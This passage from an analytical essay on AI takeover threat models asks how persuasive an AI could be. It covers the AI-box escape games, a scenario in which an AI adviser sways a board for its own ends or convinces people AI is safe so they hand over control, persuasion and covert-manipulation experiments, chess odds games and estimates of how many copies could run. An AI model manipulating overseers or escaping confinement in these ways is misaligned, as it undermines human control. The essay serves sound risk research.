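The great persuaders may also owe much of their success to circumstances. Rasputin gained influence over Russia's royal couple largely because they believed he could heal their haemophiliac son, and because the foreign-born tsarina was isolated at court. Other people noticed his influence, and some of them murdered him. Hitler spoke to a country in which many people already wanted such a leader. Steve Jobs was famous for a "reality distortion field", but it mostly helped him sell computers and phones. Even if we could copy a leader a thousand times, we couldn't expect each copy to found a movement.

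However, an AI could wait for circumstances to become favourable. Lenin failed for years before a war gave him his chance. The AI could also back many human candidates at once and put more effort into those who made progress, or try to create the crisis it needed. This plan requires less persuasive skill but more time, copies and access. It also gives opponents more opportunities, since any of the candidates might report what was happening. Taking over a society is more gradual than hacking a computer, and people notice odd events and push back.

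### The AI-box experiments

The most famous attempt to settle how persuasive a superintelligence could be was a game. In the early 2000s, people often suggested running a dangerous AI on sealed hardware, where it could talk only to its programmers. When Yudkowsky answered that the AI would persuade the programmers to release it, people replied that they could always say no. He offered to play the AI himself in a private text chat lasting at least two hours. The other player, the gatekeeper, would win a small sum by not letting him out.

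Nathan Russell played for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 that July. Both let him out. Yudkowsky then wrote rules for later games:

- The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including dropping out of character, but has to keep talking until the time is up.
- The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count.
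- Neither player may reveal anything except the result, unless both agree. Otherwise a sceptic could read the transcript and decide that those arguments would never have worked on them.

People later offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars to play, and he took on three more gatekeepers. He won the first of these games, lost the other two and stopped, because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. He disclosed only that his method involved no clever trick and that he "did it the hard way". Carl Shulman, who let him out in the third game overall, had been curious about the methods and had intended not to care about the stakes. Shulman thought Yudkowsky could not have beaten anyone with a real motive to win.

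Other people took up the game. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a pseudonymous player, Tuxedage, described winning as the AI in 2013 with a prepared script and emotional pressure. But Tuxedage also wrote that gatekeepers should win by default and that AI victories were exceptions. After a fair bit of thought, the defeated gatekeeper, SoundLogic, no longer stood by the decision to let the AI out, and compared the experience to going through a phase.

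Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They do show that someone who has firmly decided to say no can change their mind over a text chat. We can learn little else from them, because there were few games, the players chose to take part, and the secrecy prevents anyone from checking what happened. The rules also give the gatekeeper sole authority to release the AI and forbid consulting real friends, whereas a sensible company would require a second person's approval. They even let the AI player meet a demand for a cancer cure by declaring that the cure works.

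The two expensive losses don't show that real stakes protect people, either. A real gatekeeper would have more to fear than losing a bet, but also more to gain, since the machine might really be able to cure diseases. The gatekeeper would also be talking to something cleverer than Yudkowsky. Sceptics of the game point out that prisoners seldom talk their way out of prison, but it does happen. In 2015 two murderers escaped from a prison in New York State with tools that an employee had smuggled in after they won her affection.

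### A slight edge with the right people

An AI system would not need extraordinary powers of persuasion if a few well-placed people already trusted it. On this argument, a system only slightly better than a good human adviser could gain a great deal by influencing the leaders of an AI company, who already expect good things from AI and may be fond of what they have built. The company's models talk to an enormous number of users and write code that others run all over the world. A likeable AI might also attract admirers of its own, bring together a handful of talented people who would never otherwise have cooperated, and rely on them for much of the clever thinking.

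The nine directors show when a slight edge matters. Suppose each approves the system's recommendation with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that at least five approve is

$$\Pr(\text{majority})=\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{9-k}$$

If the directors are evenly balanced, with $p$ at 0.5, raising $p$ to 0.6 lifts the system's chance of a majority from 50% to about 73%. If they distrust the system and $p$ is only 0.1, the same ten-point increase raises that chance from about 0.1% to 2%. So a small advantage in persuasion helps most when the directors already have considerable trust in the system. Real directors also talk to each other, which could help the system if one persuaded director wins over the rest, or ruin its chances if a suspicious director compares what the system told each of them.

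This version of superpersuasion seems the most plausible, and it hardly requires superhuman persuasion. Its weak point is the size of the final request. A board that approves a new chief executive may balk at giving up the power to dismiss one, and an adviser that asks for too much can quickly lose the trust it has built. Rival directors may also have AI advisers of their own. But the system might never have to make an alarming request. If it could convince people that AI systems are now safe to rely on, they would hand over more control for ordinary commercial reasons. They would do much the same if the systems really were safe, so their willingness to hand over control would not by itself show whether the systems were safe.

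### Influence that isn't persuasion

Much of what looks like persuasion is exchange. A car salesman can offer a test drive, and an employer can offer money and status. An AI that hires someone online to collect a parcel only has to persuade them that it will pay. Blackmail requires a secret and a way to reveal it. An AI could gain power in these ways, but they depend on resources and access, so a scenario should count them under those categories rather than under persuasive ability.

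Good advice is harder to classify. If directors follow an AI because its forecasts keep coming true, its influence comes from skill at forecasting, and they would soon stop listening to a fluent system with worse forecasts. An AI would also gain followers by running a company or a government much better than people could, even if its writing was dull. It could then use their trust to win support for a recommendation that served its own ends, and only this last step needs to involve persuasion or deceit.

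Distinguishing persuasion from bribery and good advice matters partly because the defences differ. Payment limits and audits can catch bribery, but they can't stop an adviser from gaining influence by giving advice that is nearly always good. The distinction also helps avoid the common mistake of showing that an AI could gain influence through payment or advice, then writing as if it could persuade anyone to do anything. Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they reject the idea that an AI could hypnotise people and conclude that an AI confined to words is harmless.

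### Seven questions for any persuasion claim

"It could persuade them" is as incomplete as "it could take over the company". Anyone who makes such a claim should be able to answer these questions:

1. Whom does the system have to persuade? It may need one particular person, a majority of a board, or any one of a million users. The last is much the easiest, because the system can keep trying until it finds someone susceptible.
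2. Of what? Agreeing with a statement costs nothing. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor criticise persuasion tests in which people merely reported a belief or gave up a £20 bonus to charity, since many people give to charity anyway.
3. By which channel? Text, voice and video differ in how much they convey, and in how much the system learns in return.
4. For how long? A single chat allows one line of attack, while daily contact allows the system to learn from its mistakes.
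5. With what prior trust? The listener may know that the speaker is an AI, and may have found it reliable or been told to expect manipulation.
6. Against what counter-argument? A colleague, a rival or another AI may be making the opposite case, and the listener may be free to ask them.
7. How lastingly? SoundLogic's change of heart came too late to matter, because one moment of agreement was enough to open the box. A chief executive who owes the job to a vote needs the directors to keep their minds made up.

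A claim that answers all seven might be that, after a year of daily written advice that has made the company money, an AI system can get at least five of the nine directors to vote for its candidate. The directors know the system is an AI, the finance director argues against the choice, and those who voted for the candidate still support the appointment six months later. This claim is much smaller than "superpersuasion" usually suggests, but researchers could design an experiment to test most of its parts.

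## What experiments show about AI persuasion

Experiments on AI persuasion have mostly studied short conversations between an AI and a paid participant, and none has been run on a real board. The participant rates a political statement from 0 to 100, chats with the AI for several minutes and rates the statement again, while a control group chats about something neutral. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points. An effect of 10 points means that participants ended up, on average, 10 points closer to the AI's side than they would have been otherwise.

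### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, carried out the most direct test of whether AI can beat skilled people. They published their results in June 2026 and revised them in November, after contacting the participants again. Across four studies, 6,923 people held 18,978 typed conversations, and nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. The human persuaders were of several kinds:

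- Laypeople from an online recruitment site.
- Selected laypeople, who had won a four-round persuasion tournament.
- Elite debaters, who had competed at world championships.
- Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 conversations each in their careers.

The experts could research the issues beforehand and win bonuses of £1,000. The first three studies dealt with ten British policy proposals. AI moved opinions 8.2 points more than laypeople did, 4.6 more than elite debaters and 5.9 more than canvassers. The gap with debaters grows to 6.0 points when they are compared only with the AI models in their own study. Canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points, so AI had nearly twice their effect. Of the people who initially took the opposing side, 48% ended up agreeing with the AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the human groups.

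No individual human did better than the AI. The humans within each group differed surprisingly little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points after allowing for chance. None of the nearly 300 was far more persuasive than the rest, contrary to what people who argue from Hitler or Rasputin would expect. That may be because the persuaders had little chance to use charisma in typed chats with strangers, which lasted a median of 14 minutes.

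### AI at human speed

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas a human debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. In their second study, Hackenburg and colleagues removed this advantage from some of the AI models by making them wait as long as the debaters had. They also reset the target length every day so that the messages would average close to the debaters' length.

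They also gave elite debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at key moments.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before reply | Effect relative to unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | under 1 | – |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
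| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| Elite debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |

When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. So it argued about as well, message for message, as some of the best debaters in the world, and its lead came from throughput, meaning how much a persuader can say in a given time. Scenario writers who cite "AI beats the experts" as grounds for giving a superintelligence superhuman skill at persuasion are claiming more than Hackenburg and colleagues found.

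The advantage of producing text faster is also limited by how quickly people can read it. A typical conversation contained roughly six messages of 294 words each, or about 1,760 words. At 240 words a minute, reading them takes more than seven minutes, over half of a 14-minute conversation. A faster system could at most double the amount of text in the same time, even if the person did nothing but read. The directors in the boardroom would set a tighter limit, since they decide how long a paper they are willing to read.

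The comparison between fast and slow AI is imperfect because listeners enjoyed the slower chats less and felt less understood, either of which could have reduced the effect. But their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned fell nearly twice as much. The rules also held the human persuaders back somewhat, since they could not paste in text or type while waiting for a reply. A campaign with a library of prepared answers might therefore close part of the gap without any AI.

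### Why the number of claims matters

Hackenburg and colleagues think throughput works by letting the AI state more facts. An automated system counted about 37 checkable claims per conversation from the unconstrained AI and about 12 from the constrained AI. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, claim count accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once they adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between humans and AI was too small to distinguish from zero.

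Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and listeners who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from an earlier and larger set of experiments, which tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. Compared with simply telling a model to persuade, telling it to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive, while telling it to tailor its appeals to the listener's moral values made it less persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

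Nobody randomly assigned the number or accuracy of claims, so part of these associations could have other causes. For example, a persuader who knows a subject well will tend to state more facts about it and may also argue better. Still, the constrained AI used the same models but had less room to write, and its effect fell by about as much as the drop in its number of claims would predict.

It is less clear why extra claims help. Each one might add a little. A longer list might also be more likely to include the argument that a particular listener cares about. Or listeners might take a long list as a sign of a strong case, without weighing the items on it. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart, but they have very different implications for a superintelligence. If long lists work because they probably contain the right argument, a system that understood its listener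 well enough could find that argument at once and say it in ten words, and its throughput would hardly matter. If listeners respond to the number of claims, understanding them better would help the system much less.

In the 2025 experiments, personalisation made present-day models only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the listener's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included age, gender and party. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. Either these facts are little help in predicting what will persuade someone, or the models could not use them well. An adviser that had talked privately with each director for a year would know far more about them.

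### How far the pattern can stretch

A rough calculation shows how much persuasion more claims might buy. It is an illustration and not a forecast. The two AI conditions differed by 4.2 points, and the number of claims rose from 12 to 37. If every doubling of claims adds the same amount, that amount is

$$\frac{4.2}{\log_2(37/12)}\approx 2.6\ \text{points}$$

The unconstrained AI moved opinions by 13.9 points on average in the first two studies. To reach 30 points at the same rate, before rounding the 2.6, it would need about

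$$37\times2^{(30-13.9)/2.59}\approx 2{,}800\ \text{claims}$$

At the AI's rate of roughly 48 words per claim, that would take over 130,000 words, or about nine hours of reading. If this pattern holds, the listener's patience would soon limit what an AI could gain simply by making more claims.

The figure of 2,800 claims is unreliable, however, because many curves can pass through two points. A straight line, in which each extra claim adds the same amount, would reach 30 points at about 130 claims, or less than half an hour of reading. The logarithmic curve fits the thirteen groups well, but none of the AI models in the two conditions used close to 2,800 claims, and a pattern that holds up to a few dozen claims may stop holding long before then. Listeners would get bored, the best arguments would run out, and people who already agreed strongly could not move any higher on the scale.

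The calculation could also underestimate how persuasive an AI could be, because it assumes that today's models write more claims of the same quality. A more capable system might get a larger effect from the same 37 claims. Both conditions used models of the same ability, so comparing them can't show how much larger the effect would be.

### What larger models add

Comparing models of different sizes gives a little more information about quality. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 models write 720 short messages on ten American political issues and showed them to 25,982 people. Persuasiveness rose with model size, but with sharply diminishing returns. According to Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, a single message moved opinions by 5.77 points on average, about as much as one written by a human.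 The best-fitting curve predicted that a model ten times larger than the largest one tested would gain less than one point.

Larger models were more persuasive mainly because they stayed on topic and wrote coherently. Once a model could do both, making it larger hardly helped. This explanation fits the experiment, in which the messages were only about 200 words long and came from models that hadn't been trained to persuade.

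In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a chat was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a single written message from the same model. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training raised persuasion by about 1.6 points. But they found no reliable trend with size among models that AI companies had refined in their own ways after the initial training. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they took to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, which is larger than the gain expected from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

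The researchers also trained models specifically for persuasion. In the most successful method, the model drafted at least twelve replies at every turn, and a second model picked the one it expected to work best. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. Companies' own models gained less than one point.

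Calling a system "a larger model" is therefore a poor way to specify that it is more persuasive, and a scenario should state whether anyone has trained its system to persuade and on what data. The curves are weak evidence about a superintelligence, because they were fitted to models that differed mostly in fluency and factual knowledge. If a system became much more persuasive by understanding people far better than other people do, the curves would not predict that jump.

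### From opinions to actions

To get a particular chief executive elected, a system needs votes, and people who change their opinions don't always act on the new ones. In their fourth study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with a human or an AI. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation would concretely achieve.

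The AI raised donations by 21.3 points, or about 21 pence per person, and the canvassers by 6.6. This 14.7-point lead was much wider than any lead on opinions. More people gave after talking to the AI, and donors gave larger amounts.

The donation study didn't test a slowed-down AI, so we don't know whether throughput explains this result too. There is some reason to doubt that it does. In April 2026, researchers reported two experiments in which AI models tried to get 14,779 people in Britain to do things such as sign real petitions and give money to charity. The conversations raised petition signing by 19.7 points, and participants had to enter their names and email addresses to sign. Yet the effects on behaviour did not correlate with the effects on opinions. Supplying information was the best strategy for changing opinions, but it had no particular advantage in getting people to act.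 The researchers also tried eight strategies designed to produce action, such as getting people to plan when they would do it or to imagine regretting it if they didn't. All eight produced more action than supplying information did, with little difference among them.

This makes opinion experiments weaker evidence about takeover scenarios, because they could overstate or understate an AI's influence. An AI that moves opinions by 14 points might win more or fewer votes than that figure suggests. It might also get people to act without changing their minds.

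The donations also don't settle the prediction by Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will not greatly outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI greatly outperformed trained people here, but giving a pound to a children's charity is hardly against anyone's interests, and many donors will have been glad they did it.

### How long the effects last

Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants in September 2026. In the first three studies, 2,782 people rated the same issues again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger. When participants in the donation study received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversations,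 neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

Much of the fading probably happens in the first few weeks. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month. An AI that persuaded people just before an election could change the result even if most of the effect faded within a month.

The decay of a persuasive effect matters little if a system needs agreement only once, but a great deal if it needs a board's lasting support. An adviser that speaks to the directors every day could keep renewing the effect, but it is unknown whether repeated conversations strengthen it, maintain it, or work less well each time.

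### Persuasion in daily use

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* is the closest thing to a test of repeated contact, and its result suggests that secretly steering a population would be hard. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and gave people four weeks to get used to it, then randomly assigned 3,160 users to different versions. For the next eight weeks, one version argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

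The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. On a scale of 0 to 100, that is roughly 1 point and 12 points, so the open conversation shifted opinion about as much as conversations with the unconstrained AI did in the contest with human experts.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it is easy to bring up in conversations about work and money. It still came up in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users in the stealth group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. When the chatbot did mention basic income, it wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users it was nudging towards basic income had an average of three such conversations over eight weeks, which comes to about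 160 words per user, fewer than in one open conversation.

The experiment therefore shows how hard it is to fit persuasion into ordinary conversation unnoticed, but not what eight weeks of sustained argument would do. Some users noticed even this limited persuasion. The stealth group was somewhat more likely to rate the chatbot as biased or as trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it to a friend.

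A board's adviser doesn't have this problem. When the directors ask it who should run the company, they have raised the subject themselves and won't find it odd that the adviser has a view. Velez and colleagues tested something much closer to secretly influencing millions of strangers than to openly influencing nine people who want advice.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on whether people grow attached to an AI that advises them regularly. In the study, 992 people talked to a Google DeepMind research chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some versions of the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations or a summary of the user's life, and others had no information about the user. Changes in how close people felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they found it, came mainly from repeated use, whether or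 not the chatbot had information about them. So an adviser may not need a detailed profile of each director to become a familiar presence. But the chatbot was not trying to steer anyone towards a chosen goal, and five days is a short time. It is still an open question whether people would do more for an AI they feel close to.

### Manipulation and warnings

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants formed a view on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some talked to a model with a hidden goal. Others talked to one that was also told to use manipulative tactics, such as playing on fear or guilt instead of giving reasons. A control group read one-sided information cards.

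In the conversations about policy, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only the goal. Often this made no significant difference to how many people changed their beliefs or acted on them. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, while casting doubt on people's surroundings or attacking an outside group was associated with more. These are correlations, and the model may have turned to fear or guilt when a conversation was already going badly.

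Akbulut and colleagues also found that the AI's advantage over the cards was largest in finance and smallest in health, and that results from India often differed from those in the other two countries. Results from one setting are therefore a weak guide to another, and nobody has measured AI persuasion in boardrooms. Counting manipulative phrases also seems a poor way to judge how dangerous a persuader is, because an adviser could win the vote without using any.

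A short warning can make AI less persuasive. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with an AI that tried to change their minds. Some first read a few sentences explaining that people can instruct AI models to persuade and that such models may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in opinion by about 48%. Telling people which side the AI would take gave no clear extra protection, and the warning did not significantly lower their general trust in AI.

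The warning's partial success is good news for the accounts employee, whose colleagues have warned her much more strongly. It also suggests that a reason for suspicion matters more than knowing that a machine is talking, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as written by AI did not make them less persuasive. Still, about half the effect remained, and the participants had read the warning only minutes before the conversation. The directors may have had a similar warning a year ago, and the adviser has usually been right since.

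### Conditions that nobody has tested

Participants in these experiments had at most a few pounds or dollars at stake, and most only had to move a slider. Someone facing a serious decision might check facts, sleep on it or ask a lawyer, which would help against a persuader that relies on making many claims, not all of them accurate. But such people also look for advice more eagerly, and may rely on whichever adviser seems to know most.

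Almost all the persuaders were also strangers to their audience. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's lead may not hold against human persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. In the boardroom, the other directors may trust the finance director who argues against the AI's candidate because they have worked together for twenty years, or they may trust the AI because it has been right about everything that year.

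The listeners also heard from only one side at a time. No one else joined the chat to object, and Akbulut and colleagues kept participants in the browser window so that they could not look up the fictitious organisations and products. Real opponents can answer claims, confer with each other and use an AI of their own. If both sides can produce 37 claims in 15 minutes, the advantage of speed may largely cancel out, though a listener who has to judge 74 claims may give up and follow whoever they already trusted. Elections already provide examples of contests between organised campaigns, and an experiment could put an AI on each side. Experiments in which one AI argues unopposed probably overestimate how persuasive it would be against a prepared rival.

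Finally, every system in these experiments falls short of superintelligence, and most are already out of date. The contest with the experts used models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are older than the leading models of late 2026. Repeating the slowed-down condition with newer models would be more useful than rerunning the full contest, where a wider lead could simply mean that the models write even more. Researchers could give each new generation of models the same 55 words and 92 seconds and match it against debaters of the same standard. If the models began to win by a growing margin, typing speed could not explain it, and the result would be the first good evidence of persuasive skill beyond that of the best humans.

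## How far intelligence can make up for missing resources

The AI that beat elite debaters by six points lost most of that lead when it had to write as slowly as they did, so part of its apparent skill came from a resource, the ability to produce a lot of text quickly. In takeover scenarios, by contrast, the system usually starts with little time, money or machinery, and the writer expects its intelligence to make up the difference. Nobody can test this on a superintelligence, but chess has a rough equivalent in odds games, where the stronger player starts without one of their pieces. The results show how much missing material a given lead in skill can make up for.

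### Chess at odds

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, rated roughly 1100, could beat Stockfish when it started without its queen. Readers objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent because it chooses moves as if the other side will reply perfectly, so it doesn't set traps that a good player would see through. A strong human who was a queen down would complicate the game and wait for mistakes.

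*Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the chess engine Komodo Dragon won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters who had an extra knight, although it was already far stronger than any human at ordinary chess. Volunteers have since trained versions of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, against a model of how people play. Leela has done much better at the same handicap, at least in blitz (games of a few minutes a side), probably in large part because of this training on human error.

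Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a stricter test, in which 19 strong players had ninety minutes each, plus thirty seconds a move, and could win prize money. Leela started 31 of the games with one rook missing. It won 18 of these, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166, although it moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once. Everyone who beat it scored at least 97% on an automatic measure of accuracy, and some players who scored 90% or more still lost.

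The Leela Chess Zero project used these games to estimate the rating a person needs to break even in slow chess. In March 2025, Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the bots, had made similar estimates for fast games, and a reader quoted them in a comment on *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*. The two columns use different rating scales.

| Leela starts without | Fast game, 5 minutes plus 3 seconds a move (Lichess blitz rating) | Slow game, 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move (FIDE rating) |
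|---|---|---|
| a knight | 3200 | about 2600 |
| a rook | 3050 | about 2400 |
| a queen | 2550 | – |

Magnus Carlsen had a Lichess blitz rating of 3131, so even he would probably lose a fast match against the chess engine Leela if it started without a knight. With ninety minutes to think, an ordinary strong grandmaster could expect an even match at the same odds. When it gave up a rook instead, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz and 2321 in slow games. Giving the humans more time lowered its performance rating by nearly 600 points, about three times the gap between giving a knight and giving a rook in slow chess. Most of this drop comes from people playing better when they aren't rushed. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* concludes that anyone who can beat the engine in slow games with an extra knight has a "fair time control", a speed at which the match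 is even.

The chess engine Leela can overcome very large handicaps in fast games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to beat a Leela bot over thirty games in which the bot started without its queen and the player without one knight. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, with about three minutes a side. After the organisers added one second a move, Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won 20 to 14, but nobody else came out ahead. Hikaru Nakamura, another top player, lost a blitz match 14 to 2 with an extra knight. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that he then lost 9.5 to 4.5 with an extra rook, and had expected the larger handicap to make more difference.

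The much larger record of casual games probably overstates Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people move to a harder setting once they start winning, but stay where they are while they keep losing. Many also copy the engine's quick pace and play worse than usual. One commenter there had played only about fifteen ordinary games of chess, but beat Leela within nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. The commenter traded pieces until Leela had only a few possible moves, then checked that each one was harmless.

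That beginner's win may be the most useful result for scenario writers. Leela was as skilful as ever but had too few moves left for skill to matter, much as a system on an isolated server has few ways to use what it knows about people. In the Jerusalem games, however, good players with a large material advantage and plenty of time still lost more often than they won, so having more resources protects people only if they use those resources almost without error.

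The exchange rates themselves don't carry over from chess to the real world. In chess each side waits for the other to move, whereas a fast AI could take many actions while people were deciding on one. Chess players also can't hide pieces, recruit the opponent's pawns or postpone the game until they are stronger, but a weaker party in the real world would probably do the equivalent of all three. People also have options that chess lacks, such as cutting the AI's power.

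### Copies and computing power

A digital system can use more computing power to run more copies of itself. Genewein and colleagues list this among several advantages that grow as hardware improves. A system can take in several books in seconds, think faster or explore more possibilities at once, and hold far more in working memory than a person can. It can also move to a better computer. Its operators can copy it exactly, with everything it has learned, and stop and restart the copies as needed. Copies can share what they learn directly, although watching a recording of another copy's work doesn't always teach a copy what it would have learned by doing the work itself.

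A rough estimate of the number of copies needs only three figures. For every token (a word or part of a word), a model performs one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter, meaning each of the internal numbers it uses for that token. If $C$ is the usable computing power in operations per second (FLOP/s), $P$ the number of active parameters and $r$ the number of tokens each copy produces per second, the number of copies is

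$$N=\frac{C}{2\,P\,r}$$

With $10^{21}$ FLOP/s, $10^{12}$ active parameters and 50 tokens a second, this gives

$$N=\frac{10^{21}}{2\times10^{12}\times50}=10^{7}$$

or ten million copies. One company could already have supplied about that much computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the leading developers were using, in units of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the unit compares chips by their peak rate of 8-bit operations, which is about $2\times10^{15}$ a second for an H100. The last column below assumes that the whole fleet runs copies of the same trillion-parameter model at 30% of peak speed.

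| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range | Copies (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 10.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 9.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7.1 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6.0 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 3.7 |

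These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. OpenAI used about half its computing power for research and training. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes that chips run models at only 5 to 30% of their peak speed, and that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters. Depending on the figures chosen, OpenAI's fleet could run from about one million to about 200 million copies.

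The formula also leaves out memory. When a model writes, moving data in and out of memory usually takes longer than the arithmetic, and longer inputs add to both. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates what the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips, roughly 40% of global supply, could produce with the open model Kimi K2.6. If the model reads 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes, the chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second, enough for 400 million copies writing 50 tokens a second each. If it reads 128,000, the total falls to 500 million tokens a second, enough for ten million copies. An adviser that rereads a year of board papers before each answer therefore takes far more chip time than one that answers short questions.

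A copy of an AI also isn't equivalent to one human worker. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's hardware could do the work of around 7 million people on tasks that AI could already do, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. The range is wide because there are two reasonable ways to count. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in a working day, and OpenAI's models were producing perhaps 19 trillion tokens a day, which suggests 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a programming task that takes a person an hour, which suggests 2.4 to 24 million workers.

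Running Karnofsky's several hundred million copies is thus feasible for short tasks, but not yet for long ones. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run models of a fixed size is growing about 3.4-fold a year.

### When more thinking stops helping

A hundred million copies of an AI can accomplish less than their number suggests. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two teams that make the same discovery have achieved no more than one. Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

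Trammell expects AIs doing research to be much easier to coordinate than human researchers, since new copies of an AI start with the same knowledge and can read each other's logs. But the copies also share the same blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually make copies that think more differently from one another than people do. Trammell proposes measuring the problem now by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research task and seeing at what size the extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

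Economists have a standard way to describe how far one input can replace another. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies it to AI research. In a simple version, output $Y$ depends on labour $L$, which includes thinking by AI, and on capital $K$, such as machines and laboratories:

$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}+\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The parameter $\rho$ measures how well one substitutes for the other. Suppose $L$ and $K$ both start at 1, so that $Y$ is also 1, and $L$ then grows without limit. If $\rho$ is negative, the labour term shrinks to nothing and output can never exceed

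$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

This ceiling is a doubling of output when $\rho$ is −1 and a sixteenfold increase when $\rho$ is −0.25. There is no ceiling if $\rho$ is zero or positive. Two people who agree that machines are a bottleneck can therefore still disagree widely about how much unlimited intelligence would raise output.

Nobody knows how far intelligence can make up for missing resources in AI research, let alone in seizing power. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine every employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster. The interviews suggested that computing power for experiments would probably hold progress back even with 900 times as much thinking.

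### Steps that take real time

Some steps take a fixed time however many copies are thinking. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, shows what this does to a whole project. If a fraction $f$ of the work must run in real time and the system does the rest $k$ times faster, the overall speed-up is

$$S=\frac{1}{f+(1-f)/k}$$

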